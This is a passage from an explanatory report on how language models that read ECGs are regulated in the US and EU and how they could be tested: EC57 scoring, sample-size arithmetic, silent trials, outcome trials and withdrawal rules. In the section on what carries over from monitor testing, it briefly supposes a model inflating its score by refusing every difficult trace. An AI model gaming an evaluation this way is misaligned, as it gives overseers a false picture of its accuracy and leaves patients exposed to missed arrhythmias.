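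Clearance is useful evidence that a detector does roughly what an accepted detector does, but it does not show that patients live longer or have fewer strokes. Its value also depends on how well the older device works. Hospital monitors belong to this class, and Drew and colleagues found that 89% of the arrhythmia alarms they checked were false, so a new monitor could match an older one and still raise mostly false alarms.

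Published evidence of how AI medical devices affect patients is rare. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial registry and the research literature for studies of the 1,357 AI devices the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. The search would have missed unpublished tests that makers gave to the FDA, so the other devices may have been tested. However, unpublished tests would be of little help to a hospital choosing between products.

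If no suitable earlier device exists, a maker can ask the FDA to create a new category through the De Novo process. Makers of later products can then use the first one for comparison. *FDA Sets New Rules for AI Software That Flags Possible Heart Conditions* (Blankenship, 2026) reports that the FDA has put AI software that flags possible cardiovascular conditions in class II, which may give makers another category to use. The FDA would probably still ask extra questions about a language model in any of these categories, because it can give different answers to the same ECG and invent findings.

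### Has the FDA authorised a language model to read ECGs?

By September 2026, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive. A few generative products have a "breakthrough" designation, which gives the maker more help from the FDA during development and review but does not permit sales. MedTech Dive's examples are for chest X-rays and pathology images. The FDA has also admitted some generative products to a pilot called TEMPO, which lets companies collect data from real use without prior authorisation. One participant offers therapy by phone with an AI voice agent.

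An outside panel that advises the FDA saw heightened risk in generative AI when it met in November 2024, according to *FDA advisory panel sees heightened risk in connection with GenAI* (McCarty, 2024). MedTech Dive reported that experts at a 2025 meeting raised concerns about people who turn to unregulated chatbots for mental health support. In its own summary for the advisers, however, the FDA described its approach to generative devices as similar in many ways to its approach to other AI devices.

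In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments by 19 October. The paper changes no rules and is not draft guidance. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes its main ideas, under which the FDA would judge a product's risk on two scales: how much the software does by itself and how much harm a wrong output could cause. A program that summarises a routine ECG report would rank low on these scales, while one that silences alarms in intensive care without a nurse's approval would rank near the top.

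The FDA is also considering a competence test "inspired, at a high level, by how human clinicians are evaluated", according to a paper quoted in Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). A product would first have to answer standard test questions and then perform competently in clinical settings. The FDA would evaluate the finished product, not just the language model inside it.

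Lenz objects that the paper does not explain how a maker should define what a generative device has to do, although any pass mark depends on that definition. Writing that definition is manageable for a product that only answers whether AF is present, but much harder for one that answers any question about a trace.

### The European rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also starts from the maker's stated purpose. Its rule for software, Rule 11, assigns a class according to the decision that the software informs:

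| Purpose of the software | Class |
|---|---|
| Informing decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa |
| The same, if the decision could lead to serious deterioration or surgery | IIb |
| The same, if the decision could lead to death or irreversible deterioration | III |
| Monitoring the body's processes | IIa |
| The same, for vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger | IIb |

ECG software is therefore at least class IIa, and software that monitors for ventricular fibrillation is at least class IIb. Software in these classes needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks the maker's evidence. Rule 11 has no equivalent of the American exemption, so software that suggests treatments from a written diagnosis of AF is normally a device in Europe.

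The AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems, which include any system that is a medical device needing a notified body's approval, or a safety component of one. The maker has to manage risks throughout the product's life, use suitable training data, keep automatic records and design the product for human oversight, which includes helping users stay alert to automation bias.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2027 for AI in medical devices, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

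ECG software is still regulated during the delay because the Medical Device Regulation already applies. The two laws may change again. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making the device rules the primary framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026).

### A hospital product, a doctor and a patient

A company might sell hospitals a program that uses a language model to analyze monitor traces and flag arrhythmias. In the United States, this program is a device and fits the description of an arrhythmia detector. Having a nurse confirm each flag does not exempt it, because it fails the exemption's first condition no matter who checks the result. In Europe, it would need a notified body's approval now and would have to meet the AI Act's requirements from August 2028.

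A European hospital that builds such a program for its own patients can skip some of these steps only if no equivalent product on the market meets those patients' needs. Hospitals would find it hard to show this for common arrhythmias, since dedicated detectors are already on sale and usually do better.

A doctor who pastes an ECG into ChatGPT is unlikely to break device law, because the FDA regulates products and generally not how doctors practise. The doctor is still responsible for the diagnosis, and may break privacy law by uploading a trace with the patient's name on it. Doctors' groups have lobbied the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative medical devices, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). This change would not necessarily help a doctor who uses ChatGPT,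 because a general-purpose chatbot is not such a device.

In Europe, the AI Act also imposes a provider's duties on anyone who changes the purpose of a general AI system so that it becomes high-risk. From August 2028, those duties could fall on a hospital that told its staff to screen ECGs with a chatbot. It is unclear whether they would apply to a doctor who used a chatbot this way once.

An app sold to patients for reading ECGs can't use the American exemption, which covers only advice to health professionals. But MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots do not currently fall under the FDA's authority. If a patient uploads a smartwatch strip to a chatbot for a second opinion, the watch may therefore contain an authorised AF detector while the chatbot has had no medical review. Patients are also less able than doctors or nurses to recognise a wrong reading.

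In late 2025, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional, and Anthropic's required a qualified professional to review medical advice before a business passed it on to consumers. These terms offer limited protection because providers can change them at any time, and they do not stop a chatbot from answering when someone uploads an ECG.

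### When the provider updates the model

A maker normally needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for AI products, which makers may want to improve several times a year. Since the end of 2022, US law has let the FDA approve changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan has three parts:

1. A description of the changes the maker expects to make.
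2. The method for developing and testing each change, including the results it must achieve.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks.

If a change stays within the plan and passes the tests, the maker can release it without a new application. This works well for a company that wants to retrain its own AF detector on more ECGs. Under a similar provision in the AI Act, a system that continues to learn does not need a new assessment for changes the maker set out at the first one.

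A product built on another company's language model is harder to fit into such a plan, because the model's provider decides what to change and when, and may not disclose the details. MedTech Dive notes that both the device maker and the FDA may struggle to find out how the underlying model works. The maker can keep one fixed version and include the switch to the next one in the plan. But providers eventually withdraw old versions, and if the replacement fails the tests, the maker has no approved product to sell.

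The tests also have to cover each abnormality separately. In Göttingen, ChatGPT-5 did better than ChatGPT-4 overall but found only half as many of the prolonged QTc intervals. A plan that set a pass mark only for the overall score would have allowed that change. Some of the older model's additional detections may have been lucky guesses, but a hospital would want to know about the drop before updating.

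Lenz thinks change control plans could help with generative devices but notes that a device's performance may drift even without a distinct change. The FDA's discussion paper suggests that model providers could voluntarily give the agency confidential information about their models in a "master file". According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), filing one would not authorise the model for medical use, and the device maker would still have to prove its own product safe and effective. Europe's AI Act goes further in one respect, since it has required providers of general-purpose models since August 2025 to give companies that build on them documentation of the models' capabilities and limits.

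### Are the rules too slow or too strict?

The argument that regulation lags is strongest for patients, who can already upload an ECG to a chatbot while the FDA has only begun to collect opinions on generative devices. The agency received hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots, whether or not companies market them for health. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, considers commercial chatbots one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health.

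Others worry that strict or unclear rules keep useful tools away from patients. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device companies, told MedTech Dive that many developers are staying with administrative software until the FDA clarifies its requirements, because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig". A tool that read ECGs well could be especially valuable in a clinic without a cardiologist, and patients there would be worse off for each year it was delayed.

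For ECGs, the second argument is weak at present. General-purpose models have performed poorly in most tests on ordinary hospital recordings, and the dedicated detectors that outperform them have a well-used route to market. So the rules probably block little of value for this task. That would change if a newer model, perhaps with measuring tools, proved as accurate as a good detector and explained its findings reliably.

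The FDA is considering accepting more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz doubts that this will happen, since the agency has been reluctant to make this trade in the past. The trade would also work better for false alarms than for missed arrhythmias, because staff notice false alarms as they occur but learn of a missed arrhythmia only if the patient deteriorates or someone reviews recordings that the software did not flag. A company could therefore report fewer complaints while its product missed more arrhythmias.

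Extending the rules to all chatbots might lead providers to block every question about ECGs, even harmless ones such as what a QRS complex is. But the present rules discourage companies from testing their chatbots on ECGs and advertising the results, because doing so risks having the chatbot classed as a medical device. A company that makes no claims can let its chatbot answer the same questions without publishing any evidence.

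## What evidence would show that a model is safe enough to use?

A hospital would first need results from one fixed version of the model, tested on several hundred patients with each dangerous arrhythmia. It would then need a silent trial alongside the existing monitor and a trial that measures patient outcomes. Most published tests of language models on ECGs are at the first stage and include far fewer patients. Makers of ordinary arrhythmia detectors already follow written test standards, parts of which would work for a language model.

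### How EC57 scores a detector

The main American test method is EC57, from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI). The American National Standards Institute lists AAMI's 2012 edition, reaffirmed in 2020, as the most recent. The method is older. AAMI's *Testing and reporting performance results of cardiac rhythm and ST segment measurement* (1998) already used five collections of recordings in which experts had labelled the beats or rhythms:

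| Collection | Recordings | Length of each |
|---|---|---|
| American Heart Association (ventricular arrhythmias) | 80 | 35 minutes |
| MIT–BIH (mixed arrhythmias) | 48 | 30 minutes |
| European ST-T (ST segment changes) | 90 | 2 hours |
| Noise Stress Test | 12 | 30 minutes |
| Creighton University (sustained ventricular arrhythmias) | 35 | 8 minutes |

Under the 1998 edition, a test of beat detection works as follows:

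1. The tester feeds each recording to the detector from beginning to end. The first five minutes are a learning period and do not count.
2. The detector, or a program attached to it, writes a file with the time and type of every beat. The types are normal, early from above the ventricles, early from the ventricles, a fusion of a normal and a ventricular beat, and paced or unclassifiable.
3. A second program pairs these beats with the experts' beats. Two beats match if they are no more than 150 ms apart.
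4. The program counts the matches and errors, then calculates sensitivity and positive predictive value (PPV) for each recording and for the whole collection.

Suppose the experts mark an early ventricular beat at 400.0 seconds. If the detector marks a ventricular beat at 400.1 seconds, it is correct. If it marks a normal beat there, it has found the beat but missed the abnormality. If its nearest mark is at 400.2 seconds, the program counts one missed beat and one false detection.

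A detector could find most single beats and still break up a run of ventricular tachycardia, so EC57 scores pairs and runs of early beats separately. For atrial fibrillation (AF) and ventricular fibrillation, it scores detection by both episode and duration. If a patient has one AF episode of 10 minutes and another of 20 seconds, a detector that finds only the long one has an episode sensitivity of 50% but a duration sensitivity of 97%.

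Combined scores can hide a detector's failure on one patient. Suppose it finds 890 of 900 ventricular beats in one recording and 2 of 10 in another. Its pooled sensitivity is 98%, but the average of the two recordings' sensitivities is 59%. EC57 therefore requires results for every recording, and a tester who uses one recording from a collection must report results for almost all of that collection.

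EC57 does not set a pass mark. AAMI describes it as recommendations for testing, not a performance standard, and calls the results "uncertain indicators of performance in clinical settings". The number of patients is also small. EC57 excludes four pacemaker recordings from the MIT–BIH totals, which leaves 44. A detector that worked on all 44 could still fail on about 7% of patients, no matter how many heartbeats it labelled correctly.

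### What the monitor and alarm standards require

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) has separate standards for different kinds of ECG equipment. The standard for monitors in hospitals and ambulances is IEC 60601-2-27, part of the IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2011). It counts the time a monitor takes to raise a heart rate alarm as essential performance. The maker must also test the monitor on two VT traces, at 206 and 195 beats a minute, each at normal, half and double height. It must disclose how long the alarm takes and whether the monitor fails to sound on either trace, but that clause doesn't require the alarm to sound.

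Another test uses alternating large and small beats. In one of these traces, a monitor that counts every QRS complex shows a rate of 80, while one that counts only the large ones shows 40. The manufacturer has to state which rate its monitor shows. This test would be easy to run on chatbots and informative, given the heart rate errors that Stelling and colleagues measured.

IEC 60601-2-47, in IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2012), sets minimum performance requirements for recorders that patients wear for a day or more, if the system analyses the ECG automatically. IEC 60601-1-8 covers alarms on medical equipment generally. The version with the latest amendments, IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2020), ranks alarms by urgency so that a nurse can tell them apart. The contents list of IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2006) shows that the standard also has clauses on disclosing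 delays, on alarm logs and on what makers must disclose about "intelligent" alarm systems. A language model that ranked or silenced alarms would probably count as such a system.

The 2011 edition of IEC 60601-2-25, the standard for 12-lead ECG machines, replaced two earlier IEC standards. In merging them, the committee dropped a test of measurements on noisy traces and a test of diagnostic accuracy, according to *The New ISO/IEC Standard for Automated ECG Interpretation* (2021), a review by employees of the ECG makers GE Healthcare and Schiller. A program that measured every interval correctly but called AF a normal rhythm could therefore meet the requirements for testing its analysis.

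A draft standard, IEC 80601-2-86, would restore both tests and combine the existing ECG standards, including EC57. The IEC registered the draft on 20 May 2026. According to IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), the standard would cover watches that record an ECG for diagnosis but not fitness trackers or devices that use only a light sensor. According to the 2021 review, the draft at that time had no pass–fail criteria for automated analysis, and machine learning programs may need larger test sets than older rule-based ones.

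### What carries over to a language model

The episode scores used for heart monitors also work well for language models. A tester could cut a recording into ten-second strips, ask the model whether each strip shows atrial fibrillation, join the answers into episodes, and compare these with the episodes experts marked. Reporting results for each recording separately would be as useful for a language model as for a monitor.

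EC57's treatment of breaks in analysis is also worth copying. If a detector stops because the signal is poor, the tester reports the total time it was stopped and the beats the detector missed during that time. A language model's refusals and "cannot interpret" answers should be reported the same way, because otherwise a model could improve its score by declining every difficult trace.

Beat-by-beat scoring is harder to apply to written descriptions. "Occasional premature ventricular beats" may be correct, but it gives no beat times to match within 150 ms. The learning period also wouldn't help a model that retains nothing from earlier strips.

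Someone also has to turn the model's free text into labels. Moody explains in *Evaluating ECG Analyzers* that any method used to convert a device's output into the standard's labels becomes part of the system under test. The conversion has to be automatic and fully disclosed. In Göttingen, Soubh and colleagues converted the text by hand, without seeing the correct answers, and counted only findings that a report stated unequivocally. That was reasonable for a research study, but the choice of rule can change the measured sensitivity. Suppose a model reads 100 ECGs with AF and reports AF in 70, "irregular rhythm, consider AF" in 20 and nothing relevant in 10. Its sensitivity is 70% under the Göttingen rule and 90% under a rule that also counts "consider AF". The right rule depends on what a nurse or patient would do after reading that phrase.

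EC57 also assumes that a test is reproducible. A language model can give different answers to the same trace, so the tester should run each case several times and report the average result per run, because most users run the model only once. The extra runs do not count as extra patients. Five correct runs on each of 60 ECGs give 300 correct answers, but only 60 chances to find a kind of trace that the model always misreads.

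### Has the model already seen the test?

Four of the five EC57 collections are free to download, according to MEDTEQ's *IEC 60601-2-47 (AAMI/ANSI EC 57) Databases*, and anyone can buy the fifth. If developers use these test recordings while building a detector, they may tune it to them without meaning to, and its score then becomes a poor guide to how it will perform on real patients. Moody warned about this problem long before language models existed.

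A hospital that tests a commercial language model usually doesn't know which recordings the model was trained on, whereas the developer of an ordinary detector does. The training data may include the test traces, the experts' labels or a textbook page that discusses a particular recording. Even the two VT traces for monitor alarms are online, so the model could have been trained on them.

The best way to avoid testing a model on recordings it has memorised is to use ones made after its training ended, from hospitals that have never published them. Testing it on public collections as well gives a rough check, because a model that does much better on old public traces than on new ones of similar difficulty has probably memorised some of the public ones. The hospital should also make sure the provider does not keep the test recordings, which could be used to train the next version.

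### How many cases are enough?

Suppose a model misses a fraction p of all true cases. The chance that it misses none of n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that is still plausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

| True cases, none missed | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 9 | 28% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
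| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row of the table is the Göttingen study, which included nine patients with AF. The table gives the exact figure for this study because the approximation is poor for so few cases. Even a model that detected AF in all nine patients could still have missed more than a quarter of AF cases in wider use. Soubh and colleagues call their study exploratory and did not calculate a sample size in advance. It was large enough to show that the models were bad at finding AF, but it would have been too small to show that they were good at it.

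To show that its miss rate for an arrhythmia is below 1%, a model must detect about 300 cases without a miss. If 1% of recordings show the arrhythmia, finding that many cases takes about 30,000 unselected recordings. Two cardiologists spending two minutes each on every recording would need 2,000 hours in total. Mobitz type II heart block appeared in fewer than 0.002% of the recordings that Huang and colleagues collected, so testing for it would take at least 15 million recordings.

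One miss raises the requirement to about 470 cases, and two misses raise it to about 630. A good model can fail the 300-case test. If its true miss rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of missing none of 300 cases. A developer who wanted an 80% chance of showing that the model's miss rate is below 1% would need about 1,900 cases.

Searching hospital records for confirmed cases saves work and is a sensible way to measure sensitivity, provided researchers do not choose only clear examples. These cases cannot be used to estimate the positive predictive value on a ward, which depends on how common the arrhythmia is there, so researchers also need a large run of unselected recordings.

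The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. Three weeks of monitoring without a false alarm would suggest a rate below one a week if false alarms occurred independently, but they don't. One patient in San Francisco produced 45% of the arrhythmia alarms, so monitoring one patient for three weeks provides much weaker evidence than monitoring 21 patients for one day each.

### A fixed version and unfamiliar patients

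Testing has to start with a fixed version of the model. The Göttingen researchers used the chatbots' public web pages, which did not reveal the exact version behind each name, so they recorded the platform, subscription, location and dates. Recording these details is good research practice, but a hospital could not use them to confirm that the model on its wards is the one that passed. The hospital would need a contract for a numbered version, with fixed settings and a fixed prompt.

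*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) lists the minimum that a study at this stage should report. One of the first items in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* is the intended use of the test and how it fits into existing work. The guideline also emphasises where the data came from, who labelled them and how the model performed on outside data, according to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*. Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025) cover language models specifically in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, which they intend to revise as the field changes.

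These guidelines address a problem that *TRIAGE* points out: papers on diagnostic AI often leave out how the researchers chose the threshold, how they handled missing data and how results differed between groups of patients. But a study can report every item in the guidelines and still describe a dangerous model.

Testing a model on data from several hospitals would show whether it depends on one machine, print layout or paper speed. Most of the 108 studies that Elhussain and colleagues reviewed used past recordings from public collections or a single hospital, so this test is less common than it should be.

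Separate results for each arrhythmia and patient group would reveal failures that don't show up in the average. Pacemaker patients are an obvious group to check, because EC57 leaves their recordings out of its combined scores even though AAMI acknowledges that the collections represent these patients poorly. But testing five arrhythmias in four patient groups, with 300 cases of each arrhythmia per group, would require 6,000 cases.

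Detectors should be tested separately for how they handle noise. A PhysioNet program adds measured amounts of noise to labelled ECGs, so a tester can find the level at which a detector starts to fail. For a model that reads photos, the equivalent would be shadows, creases, cropped edges and a hidden scale. The Noise Stress Test collection also contains three recordings of pure noise, which EC57 excludes from its standard tests. Asadi and colleagues found that models will diagnose an ECG that is not there, so these recordings would make an excellent extra test for a language model, which should pass only if it says the trace is unreadable.

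### Silent running

In a silent trial, the model reads live signals while staff rely on the existing monitor and never see the model's output. Patients face little risk, and researchers can find problems that stored recordings would not reveal, such as the hospital's software sending the wrong voltage scale, answers slowing down when every bed is in use, or the model raising 300 alarms a day. AAMI already asks makers of monitors that watch several patients at once for similar evidence that the algorithm still works when all the patients share the same computer.

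Trials on new patients have given reassuring results for some dedicated networks. Elhussain and colleagues list a network by Attia and colleagues that detects a weakly pumping heart. Its AUROC was 93.0% on past records and 91.8% in a later test on 16,056 new patients. They also list a study of 159 patients by Santala and colleagues, in which an AF detector on a wearable ECG had a sensitivity of 100% compared with a conventional portable recorder. Even if all 159 patients had been in AF, the true miss rate could have been almost 2%.

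Silent trials measure false alarms much better than misses because serious arrhythmias are rare. In one month, monitors in five San Francisco intensive care units correctly detected only 12 episodes of ventricular tachycardia lasting 30 seconds or more, in six patients. At that rate, the same units would need 25 months to record 300 episodes and over four years to record episodes in 300 patients.

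Someone also has to look for arrhythmias that both the model and the monitor missed, which reviewers could do by checking a random sample of the strips that neither flagged. If they checked 3,000 strips and found no arrhythmias, up to 0.1% of such strips could still be abnormal. Those 77 beds would produce more than 20 million ten-second strips in a month if they were always full, so 0.1% is about 20,000 strips. A silent trial therefore cannot replace a large collection of confirmed cases.

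### Clinicians and patient outcomes

Next, clinicians should read the same recordings with and without the model's output, including its errors at their usual frequency. This would reveal automation bias, which can make an accurate model harmful. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* describes QUADAS-C, a tool for judging whether such comparisons are fair. Its criteria include whether readers used both methods or were randomly assigned to one, and whether they read with one method without knowing the result of the other. Randomizing the order of the methods also matters, and would have helped Novotny and colleagues separate the effect of extra suggestions from that of practice.

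A small live trial can follow, with the old monitor still running. The DECIDE-AI guideline covers this early stage, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*. The trial would be too small to measure any effect on deaths, but it could show whether nurses read "low confidence" as "safe to ignore" or stop opening the explanations.

Only a randomised trial can show whether patients do better. The CONSORT-AI guideline adds 14 items to the usual checklist for reporting such a trial, including the version of the algorithm, how its input was handled, how people interacted with it and an analysis of its errors. Randomising whole wards would make sense, because alarms from one bed affect how quickly nurses respond to alarms from other beds.

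Such a trial has to be large. If 2% of patients normally suffer a cardiac arrest or another serious event, and the model cuts this to 1.5%, researchers would need about 10,800 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the 461 patients a month treated by the San Francisco units, enrolling both groups would take almost four years. Randomising by ward would require even more patients.

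Response time is a more practical main outcome for a first trial because every true alarm provides a measurement, and delays in treating ventricular fibrillation are known to increase deaths. But response time alone is not enough if the model also leads to more treatment. In the LOOP trial, implanted recorders detected far more atrial fibrillation without clearly preventing strokes, so counting only diagnoses would have made them look successful.

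### When to switch it off

Even a good trial tests only one version of a model, on one group of patients, during one period. A hospital can watch for changes in the model by rerunning it on a private set of recordings every week and after each update. This might reveal faults like the bug that sent some Grok queries to ChatGPT-4. These reruns would not detect changes in the patients or the electrodes, so cardiologists also need to review a sample of recent recordings, including some the model did not flag.

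Hospitals should set the rules for withdrawing a model before they start using it, when nobody has a reason to explain away bad results. Suppose a hospital accepts a miss rate of 1% for AF, and every three months cardiologists check the model's answers on 300 newly confirmed cases. They would expect three misses per check, and the rule might be to switch the model off if there are seven or more. A model that still misses 1% would then have only about a 3% chance of being withdrawn at each check, while one whose miss rate has risen to 3% would have a 79% chance of being withdrawn at the first check.

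For ventricular fibrillation, one miss that a working monitor would have caught should be enough to suspend the model until someone finds the cause. Waiting for seven misses would be indefensible. False alarms also need a limit, perhaps in alarms per bed per day, because staff who hear too many will start to ignore or silence them.

### Who decides, and better than what?

The standards do not set an acceptable error rate. *The New ISO/IEC Standard for Automated ECG Interpretation* argues that performance has to suit the intended use, which is true but lets the maker propose both the use and the target. Regulators provide a check on this by comparing new devices with older ones. But how to weigh a missed arrhythmia against a false alarm is partly a value judgement, and the people affected by the errors should have a say in it. That means nurses as well as cardiologists on a ward, and patients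 for a consumer product. Whoever decides should set the acceptable error rates before seeing the results.

If the model would replace a cardiologist's reading, a cardiologist is the right comparison. But if cardiologists also supply the answers used for scoring, the model cannot score higher than they do, even when it is right and they are wrong. Taking those answers from an independent test, such as an angiogram for a blocked artery, avoids this problem.

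For long recordings, the realistic comparison is often with a technician, since technicians actually do the work. The software that Johnson and colleagues tested looked like an improvement over technicians, although its false alarms would have made it look flawed next to a perfect reader.

The existing monitor is the natural comparison on a ward, but it sets a low standard. When 89% of arrhythmia alarms are false, a model could halve the number of false alarms and most of its alarms would still be false. Such a model might be worth using if it missed no more arrhythmias than the monitor, so the trial should require a reduction in either false alarms or missed arrhythmias and set a strict limit on any increase in the other.

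A chatbot for patients should be compared with what they would do without it, because they may still see a doctor. Supporters often compare it with no reading at all, which makes almost any model seem useful because every case it finds counts as a gain. Suppose 100 people with palpitations have AF, and 60 of them would seek care without a chatbot. If they all follow its advice, the chatbot helps only if it finds more than 60 cases. GPT-4o found 41.5% of AF cases in the large Munich study. At that rate, about 42 of the 100 would seek care and 58 would stay at home, 18 more than without the chatbot.
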